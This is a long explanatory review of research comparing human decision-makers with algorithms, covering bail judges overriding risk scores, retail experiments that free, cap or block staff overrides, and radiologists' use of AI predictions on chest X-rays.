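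Angelova and colleagues repeated this for many score cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate. They then took each judge's misconduct rate and subtracted the algorithm's at the same release rate. A positive difference means the judge did worse than the algorithm. If a judge overrides the tool only to detain more people, and still detains them in order of their scores, the difference is zero. The measure therefore captures how well judges choose whom to release, regardless of how many they release.

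### Nine judges in ten

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest, both from 1 to 6. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. They generally decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted under five minutes.

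About 90% of the judges (standard error 6 percentage points) did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. Angelova and colleagues reported the same split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than someone choosing at random whom to release. This estimate is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%.

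The estimates imply, surprisingly, that the judges detained people who were less risky on average than the ones they released. The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct, or about 13.2 per 100 defendants overall. The study estimates that releasing everyone would have produced 14.7 per 100, so the 17 in every 100 whom the judges detained would have added only 1.5 cases, a rate of about 9%. A more flexible way of extending the trend gives 13.5 per 100, which puts the detained group's rate at about 2%. That is hard to believe for a group that includes many people with the highest scores, so the exact size of the judges' shortfall should be treated with some caution.

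The ranking of judges against the algorithm seems more robust. In one check, Angelova and colleagues extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result also held when they looked separately at missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests.

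In another study of New York City, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News. This is compatible with the higher figure above because it is a minimum and counts only systematic mistakes, while a judge can also do worse than an algorithm by being inconsistent.

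### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a stronger and a weaker group to see how they differed. A judge counted as stronger if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so the stronger group includes judges who are probably worse than the algorithm. As a group, though, the stronger judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the weaker judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

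The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records, so a court couldn't identify its better judges by counting overrides. Years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation and having been a prosecutor didn't predict skill either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but that estimate is rough because it is based on only 62 judges.

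Stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used private information, meaning the parts of the report that the score left out. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff, such as that a defendant posed a threat to a victim, even though these warnings did predict misconduct. At the same score, they also set cash bail about 10 percentage points more often, without a report on what the defendant could afford. Stronger judges made more use of conditions such as drug treatment or supervision.

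Some of the weaker judges' decisions depended on events that had nothing to do with the defendant. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial on another charge. Over the next four shifts, weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while stronger judges' rate didn't change significantly. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' rate down about 12 points by the second shift. Most of the additional people detained were ones the tool had recommended releasing, and misconduct among those still released hardly changed.

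These habits explain only part of the difference between the groups. Angelova and colleagues modeled the weaker judges' decisions using everything they had coded in the reports, and the errors the model could predict accounted for about 1 point of the 3.5-point shortfall. The rest looks like inconsistency, with the judges treating similar defendants differently. The same method explained almost none of the stronger judges' advantage. They evidently noticed something useful, but the researchers couldn't identify what it was. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

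### Trials in which some judges saw a score

Two randomised trials, in Wisconsin and Utah, tested whether seeing a risk score helps judges. Both used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which draws on a defendant's age and criminal history. Each jurisdiction uses its own rules to convert the scores into a recommendation.

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40% of the enrolled cases. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released without cash someone who then committed misconduct. Nobody can observe the first kind of error directly, but the share of defendants who would have behaved well should be the same in both halves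 of the trial, so it cancels out when researchers compare them.

Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% of cases to about 75%. It did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions, so the gain over people alone was close to zero.

The PSA by itself did worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who didn't need it. The PSA never made the decision alone in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its error rate, but for violent crime the whole range was worse than the judge's. They got a similar result for Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, which they told to act as the judge. A stronger model might well do better, but Llama 3 had only twelve facts about each defendant, fewer than the judge had. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier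 report on the trial, mentions that the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and, in some cases, a defence lawyer's description of the defendant's job and family.

The algorithm did worse than the judge in Wisconsin but better than nine in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city, partly because Angelova and colleagues compared judge and algorithm at the same release rate, while the Wisconsin analysis compared them at their own rates. In Wisconsin, the PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, and the judge, working without it, required cash bail from 25%. Only 5% of defendants were later arrested for a new violent crime, so by that standard nearly every extra demand for cash counts as an error. The PSA might have ranked defendants well and still done worse than the judge because of where the county had set the cut-off.

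The other part may be the judge. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), a single judge handled all the cases in the original study. We therefore can't tell whether the result reflects judges in general or one who would have been in the top tenth elsewhere.

The Utah trial is larger, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from it. Judges in four counties made their decisions from written documents, without a hearing, and received the PSA for either all of a defendant's cases or none of them.

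| Released without cash bail | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the PSA | 64% | 65% |
| Judge without the PSA | 75% | 18% |
| Judge with the PSA | 74% | 24% |

The PSA recommended release without cash about equally often in both places, but its recommendations were harsher than the Wisconsin judge's decisions and far more lenient than the Utah judges'. Seeing the PSA moved the Utah judges towards release, though they still demanded cash or refused release in most cases where it recommended release without cash. Whether this improved their decisions depends on how harmful one thinks cash bail is. Imai and colleagues find that the more harmful it is, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA.

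Both trials varied the advice but let judges overrule it, so they measure the gain over judges deciding alone, not the effect of forbidding overrides. Advice can have a large effect even when judges are free to ignore it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. One possible reason is that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the tool recommended it.

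### Should judges lose the power to overrule?

In the mid-Atlantic city, the case for removing the judges' discretion is fairly strong on the study's own measure. The tool recommended releasing about 84% of defendants, almost the same share as the judges released, so always following it would have kept the jail population about the same. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automated decisions at the judges' existing release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year. A more sophisticated algorithm using the same facts would have lowered misconduct by another 0.4 points, and 95% of the judges did worse than that algorithm.

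The judges weren't clearly fairer than the algorithm either. About a third of them treated white and non-white defendants with the same misconduct risk more equally than the algorithm did, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer. The local news site Hell Gate describes a Data Collaborative for Justice study of New York City judges who went against recommendations to release. In violent felony cases, these judges set bail for Black defendants at a rate 51% higher than for white defendants. That comparison alone can't rule out other differences between the cases, but it shows that a race-neutral tool doesn't guarantee race-neutral decisions when judges can depart from it.

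Judging roughly from the two groups' averages, nearly all of the improvement from limiting overrides would come from restraining the weaker judges, and letting the stronger ones keep their discretion would add little. The stronger group did 1.5 points better than the algorithm and the weaker group 3.5 points worse. For the overall average to be 2.4 points worse, the stronger group must have handled about 22% of cases. Ending all overrides would remove the 2.4-point gap. Ending only the weaker group's overrides would leave the whole court about 0.3 points better than the algorithm, which means perhaps 30 fewer cases of misconduct a year in a city of this size than if no judge could override.

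Even that assumes the court can tell the judges apart. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to distinguish them reliably. Past performance does help, since a judge whose estimated misconduct was 1 point further above the algorithm's in the first half of their cases was, on average, 0.69 points further above it in the second half. But building such a record takes hundreds of cases, and the weaker judges would keep making bad overrides in the meantime. A court could also cap the number of overrides, but a cap alone would not make a judge choose better ones.

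Keeping some discretion lets a court check its risk tool. If the tool decided every case, nobody with a high score would go free, and the court could no longer find out whether such people are dangerous. Angelova and colleagues could evaluate the algorithm only because judges disagreed with it and with one another. A court that automated its decisions would have to release some high-score defendants deliberately to keep checking the tool, which might be harder to defend in public than a judge's override. The law might also require a judge to make the final decision, however accurate the tool is.

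A court could choose which cases come with advice, instead of which judges may override it. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best rule of this kind in the Wisconsin data. The rule they found would give the judge the PSA only when a defendant had fairly high scores and a warning flag for violence. It would prevent only about one wrong decision per 100 cases.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, had more success by changing the advice. In their online experiment, each participant made 25 pretend hiring decisions with help from one of several algorithms. The most useful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were unsure, so it concentrated on the cases where they needed help. People using it did better than both unaided people and the best algorithm alone. Nobody has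 shown that this works on judges, who see far more cases and have more to lose from a public mistake.

Angelova and colleagues suggest two simpler remedies. The city could give the algorithm the information that stronger judges use, or teach the other judges which facts to ignore. The first would reduce the judges' advantage in private information, which would weaken the case for letting them overrule the algorithm. It depends on knowing what the stronger judges notice, which the researchers have only begun to find out.

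### Whether misconduct is the right measure

A judge who looks bad at predicting misconduct may have been trying to do something else, such as keeping a parent with young children out of jail. This is less of a concern in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, in case the judges cared more about serious crimes, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

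Imai and colleagues raise a deeper problem, which would remain even if every judge cared only about preventing crime. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not how much bail would change that. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without bail. Cash bail would cut the first defendant's chance to 10% but leave the second's unchanged. They get the same risk score, but demanding cash does some good in the first case and only harm in the second. Some defendants might even become more likely to offend after cash bail, for instance because they lose their job while in jail.

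Imai and colleagues therefore propose evaluating each decision by what would happen under every option, with explicit weights for the harm of crime, of bail itself and of imposing bail needlessly. In the Utah data, changing those weights can change whether judges appear to do better with or without the PSA. The calculation is reliable only if the researchers saw everything that influenced the judges, which is more plausible in Utah than in most courts because the judges worked from files. The data can't determine the right weights, and a judge and a defendant might choose very different ones.

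The same difficulty affects the most surprising calculation by Angelova and colleagues. They estimate that the city could release every defendant and have a lower misconduct rate than it does under the judges. This would free about 1,950 more people a year, who would gain some $58 million in earnings and government benefits. But the rate is per person released, and many more people would be free, so total misconduct would rise by about 1.5 cases per 100 defendants, or three for every 34 additional people released.

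## Shops and vending machines: free, capped and forbidden overrides

Retailers see what happens to almost everything they put on sale, whereas courts never learn what a detained defendant would have done if released. Retailers can also block staff overrides at random and compare the results. Several companies have done so, and their experiments measure the value of discretion more directly than the bail trials, in which judges always made the final decision.

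The newest experiment took place at a Chinese company that manages more than 59,000 smart vending machines and about 4,000 products. The company uses AI to decide how much stock to put in each machine. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, randomly assigned 553 of the company's workers to one of three rules. Some workers could not override the AI, some could override it freely, and the rest could make at most two downward overrides per machine. A downward override means loading less of a product than the AI planned.

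Free overrides cut stock by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Capped overrides cut stock by 1.28% without harming sales.

Free overrides probably lost the company more in margin than they saved in stock costs. Suppose a machine holds goods that cost 1,000 yuan, sells 1,000 yuan's worth a week and keeps 40% of that as margin. Free overrides would reduce sales by about 12 yuan a week, which is nearly 5 yuan of margin. They would also cut stock by about 20 yuan, but if holding stock costs 25% of its value a year, that saves only a tenth of a yuan a week. The company would lose money unless about a quarter of that 20 yuan of stock would otherwise have spoiled every week.

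### How a cap can improve overrides

Suppose a worker doubts the AI's quantities for six products in a machine, and overriding them would change the week's profit by +5, +3, −1, −2, −2 and −4 yuan. Overriding all six would lose 1 yuan. If the worker may override only two and picks the two with the best-founded doubts, profit rises by 8 yuan. The worker doesn't need to know the figures to do this, only which doubts are best founded. Picking the last two would lose 6 yuan, which is worse than overriding all six.

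A cap therefore works only if people can rank their own doubts. The weaker bail judges might have failed at this, since they gave too much weight to facts that predicted little. The vending-machine workers seem to have done it well. Under the cap, they kept about two thirds of the stock reduction that free overrides achieved (1.28% out of 1.95%). If they had made fewer overrides of the same quality, they should also have had about two thirds of the lost sales, or 0.8%. Instead, all of the lost sales came with the move from capped to free overrides, which reduced stock by only another 0.67%.

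Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation by estimating a local average treatment effect, here the average effect of an override on the products that workers actually override. They couldn't compare overridden products with the rest, because workers may pick products that are already selling badly. Random assignment avoids this problem. For example, suppose each group of workers looks after 10,000 products, and the group with free overrides changes 1,000 of them and sells 120 fewer items than the group without overrides. If the rule affects sales only through the overrides, each override reduced sales by 0.12 items on average. The same calculation for the capped group shows whether its overrides were better or just fewer. Zhao and colleagues found that workers under the cap chose better products to override.

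The method depends on the rule affecting sales only through overrides. Its results would be misleading if workers who lost their overrides also became careless about restocking.

The gains were largest for experienced workers and for products with high incentives or growing sales. This fits the idea that a cap directs overrides to where workers know and care most. Zhao and colleagues also used the experiment's data to simulate a personalised override policy, which raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%. Confirming that forecast would require a trial on real machines.

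### Car parts and the age of a product

An earlier experiment at a car-parts retailer also found that people add the most value on products with growing sales. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied a software tool that flagged parts for removal from stores. The retailer's merchants, who manage its product range, could overrule the tool and keep a part on sale. For each part, the retailer followed the tool's decision in a random 15% of stores and the merchants' decision in the other 85%. The experiment covered about 4,400 parts and 2,800 stores.

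The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profit on growth-stage parts but lowered it on mature and declining ones. The typical gain on a growth-stage part was 2.5 to 4 times the typical loss on a mature or declining one, so the overrides reduced profitability overall only because growth-stage parts were a small minority.

A new part has a short sales record, so the software has little data to work with, but a merchant may know that a popular car is just reaching the age at which that part wears out. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the record probably contains most of what the merchant knows, and an override is more likely to reflect attachment to a familiar product. The retailer could have let merchants overrule the tool only on growth-stage parts. That rule would limit which products merchants can override, whereas the vending-machine cap limits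 the number of overrides and lets workers use them on any product.

People don't always do better than algorithms when data are scarce, though. At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, human buyers traditionally made restocking decisions and could ignore an algorithm's recommendations (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *AI vs. Human Buyers*). The company then compared its buyers with algorithms whose decisions nobody could override. According to Chicago Booth's *Robotic and human buyers*, the algorithms did best with slow-moving goods such as toilet brushes. An algorithm has few sales of these goods to learn from, but a busy buyer may also give these goods little attention.

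### Price cuts at Zalando

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Each week an algorithm chooses a discount of 0% to 70% for every product in every country. Category managers, who each look after part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then lower the price but not raise it. Overridden prices accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. Other managers approve the changes in batches that can include thousands of products, but they check only the overall discount level, so their approval does little to catch a bad override.

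Both experiments blocked the category managers' price cuts for some randomly chosen groups of products and allowed them for others. Huelden and colleagues kept similar products in the same group because shoppers might otherwise switch from a blocked product to a discounted one, which would distort the comparison.

The pilot covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the bottom half of the managers' price cuts, ranked by predicted profit margin relative to the algorithm's price. The main experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked all overrides, good or bad, in the treated groups.

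| Effect of blocking overrides, on products that managers had repriced | Pilot (worst-ranked half) | Main experiment (all overrides) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Items sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | Lower, but not significantly |

The pilot's 237% looks enormous partly because the managers' prices had left so little profit. For one half of the pilot's products, that profit was negative. The pilot still shows that these price cuts sold a lot of clothes at a bad price.

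In the main experiment, blocking every override did not raise profit, because the good and bad ones roughly cancelled out. Blocking overrides ranked in the top half reduced profit. Blocking those in the bottom half appeared to raise it, as in the pilot, but the effect was not statistically significant. The two effects differed by 43 percentage points. Blocking overrides had no significant effect on revenue or profit across Zalando's whole range, most of which the managers had not overridden.

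Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount on clothes. Managers often cut a price because they expect too much stock to be left over. If the unsold clothes later need an even deeper discount, two-week profits may make the algorithm look better than it is.

Huelden and colleagues suggest using the ranking to screen overrides, allowing those with a good predicted margin and blocking the rest. The algorithm's forecasts can favor a manager's price over the one it set, they argue, because Zalando restricts the algorithm with safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. Managers can go beyond these limits, which would explain why some overrides are profitable.

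Screening tends to block overrides based on private information that the manager has and the algorithm lacks. A manager might hear that a style of boot is about to go out of fashion and want to sell the stock quickly. If the forecast doesn't include this news, the price cut will be rated low and the screen will block it. The experiments suggest that such cases were too rare or too small to make the low-ranked overrides profitable on average.

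### Why people override badly

Shop staff often have useful knowledge. Singapore Management University describes convenience-store managers who ordered more drinks than the algorithm recommended because of a heatwave, and notes that shops in business districts may sell large amounts of certain snacks for corporate events. But it is hard to use such knowledge only where it applies.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, find that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. As a result, they follow the algorithm too closely when they have valuable information and depart from it too much when they have none.

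For example, an algorithm predicts that a vending machine will sell 100 bottles of water and 100 bottles of cola next week. The worker would have guessed 70 for each. The guess for water is lower because the gym next door, whose members buy only water, will be closed. The guess for cola is just wrong. The machine ends up selling 70 bottles of water and 100 of cola.

| | Water | Cola | Total error |
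|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 70 | 100 | |
| Algorithm | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Worker alone | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Average of the two | 85 | 85 | 30 |
| Worker's figure for water, algorithm's for cola | 70 | 100 | 0 |

Changing the weight wouldn't reduce the total error. If the worker's guess gets a weight of w, the error is 30(1 − w) bottles for water and 30w for cola, which always adds up to 30. A manager who told this worker to trust the algorithm more would improve the cola prediction and worsen the water prediction by the same amount. The worker needs to ask, separately for each product, whether they know something the algorithm has left out.

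Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this online by showing people an algorithm's predictions and asking them to predict demand for 20 products. Averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's increased error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which information the algorithm used, but not how it worked, cut the error by 25%. A third experiment encouraged people to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which reduced error by 34%. People can also count evidence twice when they and the AI have both used it, a problem researchers have studied in radiology.

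Averaging produces many small changes, including to predictions about which the person knows nothing new. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) cites a 2009 analysis of forecasts at four supply-chain companies, in which small adjustments by staff tended to make the forecasts less accurate and large ones tended to improve them. A cap on the number of overrides may therefore help, because a worker allowed only two is unlikely to use one to take a single bottle out of an order.

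The number of products was part of the problem at Zalando. An average category contained about 39,000, and category managers always set the same discount for a product in every country. A jacket might sell well at 10% off in one country but need 40% off in another, and a manager who overrode the price would have to choose one discount for both. When Huelden and colleagues blocked the overrides, prices varied more between countries.

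People can also override for reasons that have little to do with the forecast. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, found that managers improved forecasts when historical data were limited or conditions were very uncertain. They made forecasts worse when under pressure from stakeholders or when their incentives conflicted with accuracy. For example, a manager might raise a forecast despite privately believing it, because colleagues are pushing for a bigger order. An accuracy bonus or a record of who asked for the change might fix that, but training in statistics wouldn't.

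*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives similar evidence from lending, where loan officers made the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profit when they collected and used more soft information, which is hard to put into a database, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's.

Convenience is another motive for overrides. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi (2019) gave workers at a Japanese drinks company advice on which products to put in their vending machines. The company paid them to increase sales, but they were reluctant to follow the advice. The main reason they gave was the extra work, according to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022). A worker who has to carry the bottles may also have reasons unrelated to demand for loading fewer of them. A cap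 limits how often workers can act on such reasons, but they can still use both overrides on the heaviest crates.

### Limiting the algorithm, or informing it

A person can set a permitted range for an algorithm's decisions in advance instead of correcting them one at a time. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) analyses this design mathematically. In its example, a petrol station's pricing software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager, who knows that the station round the corner charges $4.80, sets an upper limit of $5.00, so the final price is $5.00. The limit would not have changed a recommendation of $4.95.

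An upper limit helps whenever it takes effect and is not below the best price. Suppose the software sets a price of $5.10 and the limit lowers it to $5.00. If the best price is $4.90, the limit cuts the error from 20 cents to 10. A limit below the best price can do harm. If the best price is $5.08, the software's price was only 2 cents too high, but the limit makes it 8 cents too low.

Chen, Hu and Li prove that a fixed limit of this kind usually gives no benefit once the algorithm has plenty of good data, as long as the algorithm keeps approaching the best decision and the person's limit doesn't improve. They show that a limit can still help if the algorithm lacks relevant knowledge, such as a competitor's prices, if it assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, such as a straight line instead of a curve, or if its data contains errors. A limit is therefore mainly useful as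 protection against a faulty algorithm, and a company that improves its data and models should need it less.

A range needs no attention once someone has set it, which is useful for a firm with thousands of products. But it can't account for the news about the gym, which affects one product in one machine for one week. Workers can act on that news by overriding the algorithm's decision or, in a third design, by correcting the forecast and letting the algorithm decide.

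*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) tested this third design at a car parts chain. Merchants could adjust the demand forecasts, which an algorithm then used to decide how much stock to hold. Profitability was 4.92% higher than with full automation. In the 2020 experiment, merchants who overruled the tool's decisions lowered profitability by 5.77%.

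People may do better correcting forecasts than overriding decisions. Someone who knows that demand will rise may still be bad at working out how much more to stock, and correcting only the forecast leaves that calculation to the algorithm. But the experiments can't confirm this, because they also differed in other ways. In 2020 the merchants were deciding whether to keep parts that the tool had flagged for removal, so many of those parts were probably selling badly. A fair test would let the same merchants correct forecasts and override decisions for the same products.

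The experiment with adjusted forecasts also shows how good private information has to be. Let e be the error in the algorithm's forecast and h the merchant's adjustment. The new error is e + h, and its variance is

var(e) + var(h) + 2cov(e, h).

Merchants' adjustments add variance of their own, var(h). They reduce the total variance only if they tend to offset the algorithm's errors strongly enough that cov(e, h) is below −½var(h). For a single forecast, the adjustment must go in the right direction and be less than twice as large as the error. If a forecast is 10 units too high, subtracting 15 helps, but subtracting 25 makes it worse. Even merchants with real private information can therefore reduce accuracy. In this experiment, their adjustments added 2,361 units of variance and removed about 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770.

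Most of the benefit came from a few products. The experiment involved 24 merchants and 17,476 products, of which only 521 were in the growth stage. The merchants cut the average squared error by about 60% on those products but barely changed it on established ones. The top 10% of products by the previous year's gross margin accounted for about two thirds of the total profit gain, and the top 20% for 97%. The adjustments reduced profit on some low-margin products. Kesavan and colleagues estimate that letting merchants adjust only the top 30% would have raised profit slightly more than letting them adjust everything.

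How companies ask for workers' knowledge also matters. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021), Ibrahim, Kim and Tong recommend asking people how much the algorithm should change its forecast because of information it hasn't used, instead of asking for their own forecast. They prove that this gives more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. In the vending-machine example, if a worker forecasts 70 for both drinks, the company can't tell that the water forecast reflects the closed gym and the cola forecast is a bad guess. If the company asks for an adjustment instead, the worker says "30 fewer" for water and "no change" for cola.

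Workers may also become more willing to follow an algorithm's advice when it takes their forecasts into account, as they did in Kawaguchi's experiment.

### When the AI is wrong about many products at once

A cap of two overrides makes sense only if the AI makes few serious mistakes per machine, and sometimes it will make many. Suppose a public holiday is missing from the AI's calendar, so it plans a normal week's stock for machines in empty office buildings. A worker can see that the planned quantities are too high for 30 of a machine's 40 products, but may reduce only two, which leaves 28 overstocked. Across 1,000 such machines, workers would knowingly load 28,000 wrong quantities.

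How much this matters depends on how often such failures happen. If each overstocked product wastes 3 yuan, the cap costs 28 × 3 = 84 yuan per machine during a failure. If the cap is worth 1 yuan more than free overrides on an ordinary visit, it pays off only when failures affect fewer than one visit in 85. A trial without such a failure would show the cap's benefit but not this cost.

People can be good at noticing failures of this kind. Chen, Hu and Li describe a study of a child maltreatment hotline by Fogliato and co-authors. A technical fault had given the hotline's software incorrect inputs, so it miscalculated some risk scores. Staff were more likely to override the wrong scores than the correct ones. With a limit of a few overrides a day, they might have run out before the fault was fixed.

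A cap also hides the failure from head office. With free overrides, head office would easily notice a jump from two changes per machine to 30. Under the cap, a worker who wants to change 30 products records two overrides, the same as a worker who wants to change only two. The company can still detect the problem if it lets workers flag any number of products but automatically applies only two changes. If many workers suddenly flag the same products, someone at head office can lift the cap or stop the AI's orders.

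A permitted range works better against some failures that affect many products, because it applies to every product at once. A limit of 20 bottles per product would stop a faulty system from ordering 200 of everything. It would not help with the holiday, because a normal week's stock is within the permitted range.

Some shops have no human decision-makers. An AI agent called Luna runs Andon Market in San Francisco and hired two full-time workers for the shop's physical tasks (Fortune, 2026). Staff might be the first to notice a shelf full of unsellable goods, so the owner would need to give them a way to report it to someone with the authority to act.

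## Radiology: doctors with AI, doctors without it and AI alone

A vending-machine worker may know that the gym next door is about to close, which the algorithm can't learn from its sales records. A radiologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from medical images, often has less private information because the AI analyzes the same scan. Radiology therefore shows what happens when people and AI share much of their evidence. It also accounts for about three-quarters of the roughly 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*.

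### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether radiologists read chest X-rays better when they can see an AI's predictions. They recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and used the records of 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI, a 2019 program called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and gives a probability for each of several conditions.

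CheXpert uses only the X-ray image. Radiologists normally also have the patient's clinical history, which includes the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The experiment therefore tested radiologists with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's predictions, with the history, and with both. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability of various medical conditions and said whether each one needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart or the middle of the chest.

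Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared every answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists who had seen the X-ray and the patient's history. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with those experts. The results were similar when the standard was set in several other ways.

The AI, CheXpert, was more accurate on its own than 78% of the radiologists. Given a random scan with a condition and a random scan without it, CheXpert gives the higher probability to the scan with the condition about 85% of the time. A formula that combined its prediction with a radiologist's unaided estimate reached 88%, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's prediction didn't. Some of this information came from the clinical history, which reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

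Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the result, since radiologists who could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy responded to the AI in much the same way, and the group as a whole did about as well as the doctors who had originally read the scans.

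### How the effect depended on confidence

The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. When the AI put the probability of a condition below 20%, seeing its prediction made radiologists more accurate. When it gave a probability between about 20% and 60%, seeing the prediction made them less accurate. Too few scans had predictions above 80% to tell how seeing those predictions affected accuracy.

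The AI's effect also depended on the radiologists' own confidence. It helped those who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a condition was absent, who were usually right.

A radiologist who knew exactly how much an unsure prediction, such as 40%, was worth would never do worse on average for having seen it, because they could give it little or no weight. The radiologists did do worse, so they must have been using the predictions wrongly.

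### Correlation neglect

Correlation neglect means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. If a doctor and an AI both notice the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the shadow has been counted twice.

The mistake is easy to calculate using log-odds. The odds of a disease are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero means a probability of 50%, a positive number means the disease is more likely than not, and a negative number means it is less likely. The log-odds from separate pieces of evidence add up. Suppose the probability of disease starts at 50% and the doctor and the AI have the following evidence.

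| Evidence | Doctor's opinion | AI's opinion | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow on the scan, which both have seen | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Something only the doctor knows | −1 | | −1 |
| Something only the AI has detected | | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The doctor is undecided (log-odds of 0) and the AI leans towards disease (+0.5). A doctor who adds the two opinions gets +0.5, a probability of disease of about 62%, but the correct total is −0.5, or about 38%. Adding the opinions reverses the diagnosis, even though the AI's only new evidence was against disease.

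This doctor would still get the diagnosis wrong after trusting the AI less. Giving the AI's opinion a quarter of the weight produces +0.125, which is on the wrong side of zero. Trusting the AI less does help in closer cases. If the doctor's private evidence were −1.2 instead of −1, the doctor's opinion would be −0.2. Adding the AI's full +0.5 would give the wrong diagnosis, but adding a quarter of it would give −0.075 and the right diagnosis.

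The radiologists seem to have made both mistakes, counting shared evidence twice and giving the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models to the readings of 68 radiologists who assessed the same scans with and without AI. In the best-fitting model, doctors treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own opinion and give it a weight of 0.26, against 0.88 for their own opinion. The AI's predictions still misled these radiologists, even though on the whole they showed the opposite of automation bias.

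Agarwal and colleagues also used the same data for a more direct check. They sorted the assessments by how a doctor with correlation neglect would respond to the AI's prediction, then looked at how the radiologists' errors had changed. Error here is the distance between a radiologist's probability and the experts' yes-or-no verdict. The average error was 22 percentage points.

| How correlation neglect would move the estimate | Share of assessments | Change in error with AI |
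|---|---|---|
| The right way, and no further than it should | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| The right way, but further than it should | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
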